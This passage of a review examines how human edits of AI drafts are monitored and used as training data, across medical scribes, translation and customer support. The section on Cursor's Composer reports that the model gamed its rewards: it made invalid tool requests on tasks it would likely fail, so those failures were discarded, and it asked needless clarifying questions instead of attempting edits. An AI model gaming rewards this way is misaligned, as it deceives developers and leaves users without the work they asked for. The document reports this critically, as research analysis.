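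They nevertheless acknowledge the limits of the 97.99% figure. Clinicians can sign notes that contain errors. They may also keep standard template text they never intended to change, or old text the system carried forward from previous visits. Without the missing figures, readers can't tell how much of the text clinicians kept was useful medical content.

#### Monitoring edits over time

Some hospitals want to monitor edits as a routine safety measure. *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that, according to Jeong and colleagues, uses edit distances based on wording, meaning and clinical content. These distances roughly indicate whether clinicians are making medically important changes, but they don't show what the changes were about.

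A small edit can matter a great deal. Jinoos Yazdany, a co-author of the framework who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives an example in slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. A patient had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus, and they decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," an error that can be corrected by changing one word.

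### Do more edits mean more errors?

To find out how edits relate to errors, someone has to judge the drafts separately. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe. They filled in a survey on 356 of its drafts, usually within hours of the visit, taking a median of 38 seconds. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

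The scribe's vendor supplied edit records for 960 notes. Physicians had edited 85% of them, a far larger share than they considered faulty, although the two samples were not the same. They typically changed 9% of the words. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. They all used the same scribe, so much of this range probably reflects their specialties and habits rather than the number of errors.

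Taylor suggests tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. In the example of the 1,000 drafts, the unedited share would rise from 67% to 84% whether the drafts had improved or the editors had tired. Such a change is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which was the cause. The physicians' own ratings can't show this either, because they leave out errors the physicians didn't notice.

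A low edit rate can accompany good results. In the eye doctors' experiment described earlier, Sharma and colleagues found that doctors changed only 34 of 144 AI answers when they edited them directly. One doctor left an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong", so doctors did not always fully agree with the answers they left unedited. But when two other doctors rated the final answers, they rated the AI answers, after review and any edits, as harmful 7 times, and the answers that doctors had written from scratch 14 times.

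Frequent editing doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians saw a medically important reason to edit about 40% of the material they reviewed. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care. Their measures may have missed real improvements, or the physicians may have replaced one reasonable plan with another.

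Edit records probably also understate omissions. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes, cites an earlier test in which omissions made up 76% of the errors in notes from five scribes. *For the record*, a review of research on such systems, notes that editors may find omissions especially hard to spot. The Melbourne doctors noticed many omissions, since most of their additions restored something from the conversation, but the study did not count the ones they missed.

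The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Researchers could measure this reduction because they counted errors before and after the check. But clinicians may catch a smaller share of the errors in a scribe's more fluent text.

### Measuring the errors that editors miss

A company can measure the catch rate by inserting known errors into its drafts, as Sarti and colleagues did with translations. If it inserted 40 errors in a month, the support workers in the example would catch about 24 at their original rate and about 10 if they had tired, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

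If the company also knows how many real errors its workers corrected, it can estimate how many they missed:

errors sent = errors corrected × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

With better drafts, this gives 12 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 8 errors. With tired editors, it gives 25 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 75 errors. This makes it easy to distinguish the two situations, which had the same edit rate.

The estimate is accurate only if the inserted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the drafts have improved and workers catch 60% of the real errors, but the inserted ones are easier and they catch 80% of those. The formula then gives an estimate of three errors sent, when the actual number is eight. Inserted errors should therefore resemble mistakes the system has actually made, such as a wrong refund period, rather than obvious misspellings.

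Translation researchers use a cruder version to check whether people are paying attention. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professionals to compare human and machine translations, and mixed in some translations whose words they had shuffled into nonsense. They excluded the ratings of one person who did poorly on these. This is a good way to find people who have stopped reading, but it wouldn't find someone who reads every sentence without comparing it with the source.

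#### Using two readers

A company can also estimate the number of errors without inserting any. It asks two people to read the same drafts independently, then compares their lists. Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 18 are on both lists. The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30 errors, or 60%. If that reader found 60% of all the errors, then the 24 on their list are 60% of the total, which must be 40:

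estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the two readers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. The first reader caught about 75% of the estimated total of 40, and the second about 60%.

The second reader has to see the draft without the first reader's changes. The company could use its ordinary editors as the first readers and pay someone else to read a random sample of the same drafts. If errors are rare, though, the sample has to be large, because the estimate depends on how many errors both people find.

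The readers may also be prone to miss the same errors. Suppose the drafts contain ten more errors that neither reader could have recognised without seeing the refund policy. The real total is then 50, but the estimate is still 40. Even without such errors, the estimate will be too low if both readers find the same errors easy to spot. It therefore helps if the second reader has different knowledge or can consult the policy.

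Matters of taste raise the estimate instead. If each reader also lists six phrases that they dislike, and they choose different ones, their totals become 36 and 30 with the same 18 in common, and the estimate rises to 60. The readers therefore need to agree on what counts as an error before they start.

#### Timing the review

Review time is easier to collect. Kang and Zhang suggest looking for notes that clinicians reviewed very briefly and barely changed. The typical Melbourne draft had 168 words, which would take about 42 seconds to read at the speed Akhlaghi and colleagues assume. Lee's slides describe physicians signing notes in five seconds between patients, which is enough time to read about 20 words at that speed.

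A very short review is good evidence that nobody read the whole note. A long review is only weak evidence that errors were caught, because the clinician may have left the note open while answering the phone, or read every word without remembering that the patient had stopped taking a drug. Kang and Zhang therefore also call for regular audits of signed notes.

### What is lost when nobody keeps the records

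An audit is possible only while the evidence exists, and the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days. An auditor who finds "Continue tacrolimus" in a signed note after that may have no way to check what the doctor said. If the draft is gone too, the auditor can't tell whether the scribe or the doctor wrote it. Lee warns that an AI system that summarises the patient's history may treat such a mistake as an established fact.

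Public collections of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already happened, so they don't fill this gap. If support workers correct 60 false refund dates in a month, no customer complains and no journalist writes about it. The fault becomes public only when a worker misses one and a customer loses money. Someone relying on incident reports might think the system had made one mistake rather than 61.

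In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, so investigators can study a hazard before it causes a crash. A serious error that an editor catches in an AI draft is also a near miss, and a company that stores both the draft and the edited version already has a record of it.

Some hospitals also collect reports from clinicians. UCSF gathers physicians' feedback through the scribe's app and is developing language models to pick out serious safety problems. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) uses such feedback and 428 survey responses from 279 physicians to identify risks. Physicians can explain in their feedback what went wrong, which is often unclear from an edit, but a busy physician may correct an error without reporting it.

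Missing records can also distort tests of translation systems. Many tests compare a system's output with a reference translation that is supposed to be a reliable human version. If a translator made the reference by editing machine output and nobody kept the draft, the reference can pass for one written from scratch. Any error the translator missed then becomes part of the standard for judging other translations.

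Yamada's students, for example, often failed to correct a sentence in which Gil Amelio moved to NeXT instead of turning to it for help. If a version with this error became the reference, a system that made the same mistake would match it better than one that translated the sentence correctly. The system that produced the draft would also have an unfair advantage throughout the text, because the student would have kept much of its wording.

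Test designers already have reason to be careful about reference translations. Läubli and colleagues note that the organisers of a 2018 translation competition received several reports of badly formed ones, and that a research team had a test set retranslated because it doubted the quality of the existing translations. Post-editing may not have caused these problems, but someone who has only the finished text may be unable to rule it out. Anyone commissioning a reference translation should therefore ask whether the translator started from a machine draft and, if so, keep the draft.

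## How can a model be trained on an edit?

A developer can treat an edited draft as a text for the model to imitate, as a comparison between the original and the revision, or as a measure of how bad the original was. In experiments on summaries, a mixture of imitation and comparison worked best, but software, not people, made the edits. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a written description of the editor's preferences to its instructions.

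### Three signals from one correction

In the refund example, the context x is the customer's message, the draft y promises the money within 14 days, and the corrected reply y′ changes that to 30 days. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that such a record contains three training signals that researchers usually study separately.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the edited reply as a target text. It adjusts the model to maximise

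(1/n) Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of stored edits, i numbers them, and Σ sums over all of them. π is the model in training, and π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that it writes the edited reply y′ᵢ in the context xᵢ. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, so the logarithm for a whole reply is the sum of the logarithms for its words. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1, their logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. Training can therefore raise the sum much more by making "30" more likely than by making the words the worker left alone more likely.

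Preference training uses both versions and treats the edited one as better. Misra and colleagues use a common method, direct preference optimisation, which maximises

(1/n) Σ log σ( β log [π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)] − β log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] )

π₀ is the original model, which wrote the drafts, so each fraction is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough, so the model stays closer to the original.

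Before training, both fractions are 1 and σ is 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the reply with 30 and halves the probability of the reply with 14, σ rises to 0.67 when β is 0.5. The five words before the number are the same in both replies and cancel out, so the training concentrates on the number. Comparison is especially useful if editors improve drafts only partly, because it teaches the model only which direction is better, whereas imitation teaches it to stop where the editors stopped.

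Reinforcement learning uses the edit distance between y and y′ as a cost c, which is 0.14 for the corrected refund date. During this training the model writes new replies that no worker has edited, so the developer first needs a way to predict their cost. The developer looks for a function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)²

This is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual costs. The model then learns to write replies with the lowest average value of

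f̄(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where y is now a new reply, and the second term penalises the model for moving away from the original. f̄ is a deliberately pessimistic prediction. Many functions may fit the records about equally well, and f̄ takes the highest cost that any of them predicts. Otherwise the model might drift towards odd replies whose cost f happens to underestimate. Misra and colleagues analyse this method mathematically but did not run it, because it is hard to implement.

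The choice of signal matters most when the editor is careless:

| What the worker does with the draft | Target text | Preferred version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 14 to 30 | Reply with 30 days | 30 over 14 | 0.14 |
| Adds "Thanks for your patience" but leaves 14 | Reply with 14 days and thanks | Thanks over no thanks | 0.57 |
| Approves it unchanged | Reply with 14 days | None | 0 |

If the worker approves the wrong date, supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write the 14-day promise again, and reinforcement learning rewards the false promise as a perfect draft. Preference training does the least harm because the two versions are identical, so the model learns nothing from them. The penalty based on editing is also larger for a missing thank-you than for a false date.

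### What the theory assumes about editors

To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues define a best model, π⋆:

π⋆(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(−c(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and c(x, y) is the average cost of editing reply y in context x. The best model writes the same replies as the original, but more often writes those that people edit least. Those replies can still be false. If tired workers usually leave the 14 in, a reply with 14 has a low cost, and the best model will go on writing it.

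The main assumption about editors is the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π⋆(y′ | x) / π⋆(y | x)

q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that an editor who sees y changes it to y′, and q(y | x, y′) is the probability of the opposite change. Suppose the best model would write the reply with 30 nine times as often as the reply with 14. Then a worker who sees 14 must be nine times as likely to change it to 30 as a worker who sees 30 is to change it to 14.

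Editors can make mistakes under this assumption, but only in a fixed proportion. A worker who sometimes corrects 14 to 30 but never changes 30 to 14 breaks the equation, since the left side would divide by zero. Misra and colleagues construct an artificial editor who satisfies the assumption, but don't check it against real edits. They need the assumption to justify preference training because, if it holds, the chance that y′ is the edited version and y the draft, rather than the other way round, depends only on the difference between their average edit costs.

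They also assume that, whatever the draft, the editor has at least a small chance γ of changing it all the way to the best answer, y⋆:

q(y⋆ | x, y) ≥ γ(x) > 0

A thorough editor has a high γ, and one who makes an improvement or two and moves on has a low γ. Under these assumptions, editing multiplies the distance between the model's replies and the best model's by at most 1 − γ. This distance is 0 if the two models write each reply with the same probability and 1 if they never write the same reply. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.5, editing is guaranteed to bring them within 0.1 of the best model's replies when γ is 0.8, but only within 0.4 when γ is 0.2.

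### When should each method win?

A model trained to imitate partly edited texts can't be expected to do better than those texts, however many there are. In the theorem on supervised fine-tuning, one part of the remaining gap shrinks with more edits. The other part doesn't, and is roughly proportional to (1 − γ) · D, where D is the original model's distance from the best one.

The guarantee for preference training doesn't depend on γ, but it requires the stored pairs to cover the kinds of replies the trained model might write. If coverage is poor, the developer needs many more pairs.

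| Method | Most promising when |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Editors usually reach the best answer, or the drafts were already close to it |
| Preference training | The stored pairs cover the replies that the trained model might write |
| Reinforcement learning | The pairs give poor coverage, but edit costs follow a simple pattern and the original model often writes good replies |

For all three methods, the number of edits needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the part of the gap that more data can remove. Halving ε takes four times as many edits. These guarantees limit how badly a method can do, but it may do much better. They help a developer decide what to try, but they don't prove which method will work best on a particular set of edits.

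Partial editing matters less if the developer trains in rounds and collects new edits after each one. With a γ of 0.2, the distance would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32, and to about 0.05 after ten rounds, if we ignore errors from limited data. To limit those errors, each round needs over 50% more edits than the one before. These figures also depend on γ staying the same, but people may check less carefully as drafts improve.

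### Experiments with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on two tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), summarising a text and writing an email based on one. Each type of source text had a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A language model, Qwen 3 32B, acted as the editor and rewrote drafts to suit the list. A thorough editor applied every preference, and a partial editor applied a random selection.

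A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each kind of editor, and the researchers trained it on the edits. They then tested the trained models on 200 new tasks, always using the thorough editor to measure how much editing their drafts needed.

Besides the separate methods, they tried a combined loss, which maximises the preference formula plus λ times the supervised formula. λ sets how much imitation counts. (The paper's equation says to minimise this sum, evidently a slip, since both parts are larger for a better model.)

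| Mean edit cost | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

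The column headings show which editor supplied the training data. The cost is the edit distance divided by the draft's length, so it can exceed 1 when the editor adds a lot of text.

Some of these results fit the theory well. Supervised fine-tuning on summaries nearly halved the amount of editing needed when the training edits were thorough, but barely helped when they were partial. Preference training on emails worked equally well with both editors. But the theory doesn't explain why preference training made summaries worse than no training when the editor was thorough. Models trained on preferences, alone or in the combined loss, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The researchers cut off repeated text for every method to keep the comparison fair.

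The advantage of preference training over supervised fine-tuning for summaries with a partial editor (0.83 against 0.93) could also be due to chance. The figures are averages of three runs, and the supervised result had a standard deviation of 0.19.

For summaries, the combined loss did far better than either method alone, cutting the amount of editing by 62% even with a partial editor. For emails with a partial editor, it did no better than an untrained model. The researchers chose λ and the other settings by how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits, and they suspect this was a poor guide to how much editing would be needed later.

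#### Letting the edits choose the model

A developer who doesn't know which method will work can train a model with each and choose between them in use. Misra and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, which favours the option that has done best so far but keeps trying the others. For each new task t, it picks the model with the lowest value of

C/N − α √(log t / N)

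C is the total cost of the edits to that model's drafts so far, N is the number of drafts it has written, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose one model has an average cost of 0.4 after 100 drafts and another has 0.5 after four. With an α of 0.2, their scores are about 0.36 and 0.28. The algorithm tries the second model again because its score is lower, as four drafts are too few to rule it out.

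The bandit did not have the lowest average cost in any of the four settings because it used worse models for some tasks, but it hedged against a bad choice. At worst, it was about 0.16 behind the best method, as was the combined loss, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for preference training. The pattern was similar when another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced the editor in the test.

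In a real customer service team, however, the bandit might settle on the model whose errors were hardest to notice.

#### What simulated editors leave untested

The simulated editors enforced preferences about style and format, so the experiments don't show whether any of these methods would teach a model the right refund period. The editors also received the full list of preferences in writing, never got tired, and had no private information about the customer.

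The partial editor ignored preferences at random, so over thousands of drafts every preference appeared in some of the edits. But real editors tend to miss the same kinds of errors repeatedly. If nobody on the team notices a wrong refund period, averaging their edits won't reveal the right one, however many edits there are.

Simulated editors may also edit too much. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts directly, it always changed something, even if the draft already satisfied the preferences. They had to add a separate step in which GPT-4 first decided whether any edit was needed. Misra and colleagues list a study with human editors as future work.

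### Leaving the model's weights alone

Fine-tuning a separate model for each of a million users would be expensive, and it might undo safety properties that the developer tested before release. Gao and colleagues instead keep the model as it is and infer a written description of what the user wants. They call this framework PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. For each new task, CIPHER works as follows:

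1. It finds the most similar past tasks, either one or five of them, and retrieves the preference descriptions stored with them.
2. If there are several, the language model merges them into one.
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft. If the changes are very small, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. If they are larger, it asks the model what preference would explain them and stores the answer.

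If a support worker keeps shortening replies to complaints, CIPHER might store the description "brief and direct" and use it when drafting the next reply to a complaint. The worker can read and correct that description, which nobody can do with a change spread over billions of weights. A description could also record that refunds take up to 30 days, but a policy document would be a safer place for that fact.

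Gao and colleagues measured the total edit distance over 200 tasks, again with a simulated editor:

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all tasks, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Model given the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER's four versions cut editing by 22% to 31% for summaries and by 59% to 73% for emails, and a different version did best on each task. A single description for all summaries was worse than none, because the editor wanted news retold for young children but encyclopedia articles in bullet points. Someone who writes to both customers and colleagues could have the same problem.

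Even with CIPHER, summaries needed five times as much editing as they did when the model was given the true preferences. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences and simulated the editor, so its inferences may have been unusually accurate.

A small human evaluation gave some support. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and, by majority vote, preferred CIPHER's to those of the best competing method in 73% of cases. Three other people edited 20 outputs from CIPHER and from the model with the true preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs and 77% of the others unchanged. But these editors were applying preferences the researchers had given them, and they saw no drafts from a model without learning, so the evaluation doesn't show how much editing CIPHER would save real users.

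*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) mentions another criticism of PRELUDE, that users edit summaries instead of writing their own. If people anchor on the draft, as the Boston oncologists seemed to, their edits show what they will accept rather than what they would have written. The paper's response is that making people write from scratch would probably be worse for them and would certainly defeat the purpose of a drafting tool.

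### What translators' corrections taught earlier systems

Translation researchers had people test this kind of learning years before language models drafted emails. *Learning from Post-Editing* (Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, 2014) cites an even earlier project, from 1988, that used post-editors' corrections to fix errors in a rule-based system.

The statistical systems of the early 2010s were well suited to learning from one sentence at a time, because they relied heavily on counts of how often one phrase had translated another, and a new correction could be added to those counts. Ortiz-Martínez, García-Varea and Casacuberta (2010), in *Online Learning for Interactive Statistical Machine Translation*, updated a system in this way after every sentence, and each update took less than a tenth of a second. In tests on Xerox printer manuals, which used existing translations in place of a translator's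 corrections, the updates reduced the typing and mouse actions required by 13% for Spanish and German and 18% for French.

In a related test, the system learned better from the manuals in their original order than from shuffled sentences, because similar sentences tend to appear close together and a correction is most useful if the same problem comes up again soon.

Denkowski and colleagues also relied mainly on existing translations, but compared them with real post-edits of another system's output. Learning from independent translations raised their system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 0.6 points, while learning from post-edits raised it by 1.3. Post-edits may be better training material because they differ from the draft mainly where it needed changing.

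Neural systems have no such table of counts, so each correction has to adjust the network's weights. *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) reports the first user study of this method, in which 29 translation students corrected patent texts. When the system learned from each correction, the edit distance fell from about 35% to 30%, and keystrokes and clicks fell by 17%. This did not save the students a significant amount of time, whereas practice cut their time by 29% between the first day and the fifth.

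Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*, repeated the test with three professionals, who translated descriptions of medical equipment. Edit distance fell by 5.3 percentage points on one document and 4.2 on the other. Time per sentence fell from 37.9 to 30.4 seconds on the first but hardly changed on the second. No translator edited the same document with and without learning, so some of the difference may come from the translators rather than the systems.

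All three could tell which system was learning, because it applied their corrections of product names and grammar to later sentences. But it also sometimes "forgot" a specialist term and occasionally invented a word. Every update changes weights that the system also uses for other sentences, so correcting one sentence can cause an error in another.

Later tools could avoid some of this by looking up past corrections in a translation memory, as ModernMT does. *Synslator* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) describes another such tool. CIPHER works similarly but retrieves descriptions of preferences instead of finished sentences.

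### Choosing which changes to learn from

All these methods learn from the edited text as a whole, but one edited draft can contain several unrelated changes. In November 2026 Jeong and colleagues published a method for separating them before supervised fine-tuning. A language model, GPT-5.5, splits the difference between a medical draft and its edited version into "atomic edits", each the smallest change with a single purpose. It then labels each edit by whether it changes medical content, whether the model's input supports it, and whether it reflects a general standard or one clinician's taste.

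The developer decides which kinds of changes to exclude, and the method undoes them in the edited text. Suppose the support worker changes 14 to 30 and also adds "Sorry about the delay at our warehouse". If the model had the refund policy but no information about the warehouse, the new target text keeps the 30 and drops the apology, because training on the apology might teach the model to invent warehouse delays.

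The method is less suitable if the model never had the policy. The change from 14 to 30 would then be an ungrounded edit, so the filter would restore the 14 and the model would learn to repeat a number it had made up. It would be safer to remove the sentence from the target text, or to give the model the policy and keep the correction.

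## Does training on edits make models better or worse?

Companies that filtered their workers' feedback before training on it report better models, although the gains from edits themselves have been small. In an experiment on hospital summaries, training on unfiltered edits made models write more like doctors but also state more facts that were not in the patient's notes.

### Airbnb's case notes

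Support workers at Airbnb keep notes on each case so that a colleague who takes over knows what has happened. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts these notes during the conversation, one bullet point at a time. Workers can correct a bullet point as soon as it appears. The corrected version goes into the model's next prompt, so later notes build on it.

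Airbnb also stores the draft and the edited version for retraining. Because some edits reflect only a worker's taste or the needs of one case, a language model checks every edited bullet point and people check a sample. If an edited version fails, a more powerful model rewrites it. A language model and human reviewers then compare the versions before and after editing, and Airbnb trains only on pairs with a clear improvement. It uses both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

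The researchers tested the result on 1,200 conversations:

| Model | Completeness | Truthfulness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no extra training | 0.585 | 0.989 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Mixtral trained on annotated examples | 0.824 | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| The same model, trained further on edits | 0.842 | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4o | 0.846 | 0.995 | 0.788 | 0.876 |

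Most of the improvement came from the annotated examples. The edits added 0.006 to the overall score, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of that gain was in completeness, which measures whether the notes include things like the customer's problem and any promises the worker made. People who correct notes often add what is missing, so a model could plausibly learn to do the same from their edits.

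The edits made no real difference to truthfulness, which was already close to the maximum. The score changed by 0.001, far too little to mean anything when GPT-4o, which did the scoring, disagreed with an expert auditor about truthfulness in 6.5% of cases. Some of the training texts were the stronger model's rewrites, so the workers' own edits may account for only part of the gain.

The system is better known for cutting the time spent on each case by 3%, and by up to 9% on complex cases. These figures compare sites that got the new notes with sites that still got one summary at the end of the conversation, so they measure the effect of the whole new workflow. Workers no longer had to write most notes by hand, which could have saved them that time even if the model had never learned from an edit.

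### Asking workers for reasons

An edit pair shows what a worker changed but not why. Airbnb tried asking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report a pilot in which 40 support workers gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases while serving customers. The system showed two suggested replies, and the worker gave four kinds of feedback:

- which reply was better, and by how much
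- whether they had used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what information was missing, such as a policy the model had not found

Airbnb retrained the models that find and rank documents as well as the one that writes replies. For comparison, it trained versions on its older annotations, which people had made in spreadsheets and other tools outside live work.

| | Before | Older annotations | Live feedback |
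|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Relevance of the top eight documents | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Workers' use of the suggested replies also rose by 4.5%. These gains are larger than those from edits to the notes, but the scores aren't comparable because the two systems do different jobs. The advantage over the older annotations may be somewhat overstated, because the test cases came from the same live feedback as the new data.

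Even feedback that people gave deliberately needed filtering. A language model discarded 14.3% of the examples before Airbnb trained the document search and 34.5% before it trained the reply writer. Without the filter, the search found fewer relevant documents (0.670 versus 0.708), and the replies cited sources less accurately but were just as correct.

Workers' preferences were not always a good guide to accuracy. Training on replies that workers strongly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the training data included only preferred replies that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Workers may like a reply for its tone but check its facts more carefully when they have to send it.

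The flag for missing information is probably the biggest advantage over silent edits, which don't show whether the model ignored a policy or never received it. If a worker flags the refund policy as missing, the company can add the document.

Workers need to give this flag while the case is fresh. In a further test on about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the flags workers gave immediately and 63.9% of those they gave after the conversation. For the other three kinds of feedback, timing made little difference.

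Giving the requested feedback takes effort, however. Each worker in the pilot annotated about 11 cases a day, on a messaging channel where customers expected a reply within hours. Zhao and colleagues say these workers stayed about as productive as their coworkers, but someone handling live chats has less time to explain edits. A company could store every edit and ask workers to explain only a few.

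### Learning from acceptance and rejection

Feedback can be as small as a single keystroke. Cursor's code editor has a feature named Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained Tab by reinforcement learning on suggestions that users had accepted or rejected. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so the company had plenty of data.

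In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model does best to stay silent when it expects a lower chance. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.

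The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly cut out suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code had fewer errors.

Acceptance can also reward the wrong kind of suggestion. GitHub originally trained Copilot's completions for the highest acceptance rate, then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also optimises for how many characters programmers accept and keep. This is a better signal because programmers often delete code soon after accepting it, but it also counts kept code that has hidden faults.

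Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company deploys a new version, turns users' responses into rewards and retrains the model, in a cycle that can repeat as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

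Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The company discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a faulty command. The model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Later, it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

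The company fixed both problems, and its researchers argue that such tricks are less likely to work in real use because users notice when a tool doesn't help. This is a fair point about an agent that keeps asking questions, but it is much less reassuring about code that looks right and contains a security flaw, since the programmer has no reason to complain.

Corrections can teach a model more than acceptance and rejection alone. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech, where support workers handle requests such as credit applications and account checks. A model suggests the next step, such as clicking a button or sending a message. If the worker rejects the suggestion and does something else, the system stores that action as the correct one.

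When the researchers added 40,000 of these corrections to 170,000 examples of ordinary work, the model's accuracy on previously rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, but it still got about three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed (71.3% before, 71.1% after).

Preference training on the same feedback brought no gain. Borovkov and colleagues suspect this was partly because the rejections were a mixed signal. They analysed 9,370 of them and estimated that 37.2% reflected a worker's preferences or optional steps rather than a mistake by the model. A method that treats every rejected action as worse than its replacement will teach the model many differences that don't matter.

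### Edits based on facts the model never had

Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit, based on 30,000 consultations in which doctors from over 50 specialties used Abridge's scribe. This is the share of edited notes with at least one such edit, so the share of all edits that are ungrounded may be much lower. A doctor may add a recent test result or something a colleague mentioned. The addition improves the note, but a model trained on it may learn to make up similar details.

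Abridge's records are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested this risk on MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, using 5,821 hospital stays. They worked in three steps:

1. Three small open models each drafted a summary of every patient's stay from the notes written before discharge.
2. GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the medical content of the summary that the patient's doctor had written, and then to match its style.
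3. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its own drafts.

The edits are therefore simulated, but the details they add come from real doctors, and some of these details do not appear in the earlier notes. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

Training on all the edits had these effects:

| Model | Agreement with the doctor's summary | Factual accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
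|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Agreement measures how closely the medical terms in the model's summary match those in the doctor's. Factual accuracy measures whether the notes support what the summary states. A hospital that looked only at agreement would conclude that training had worked very well.

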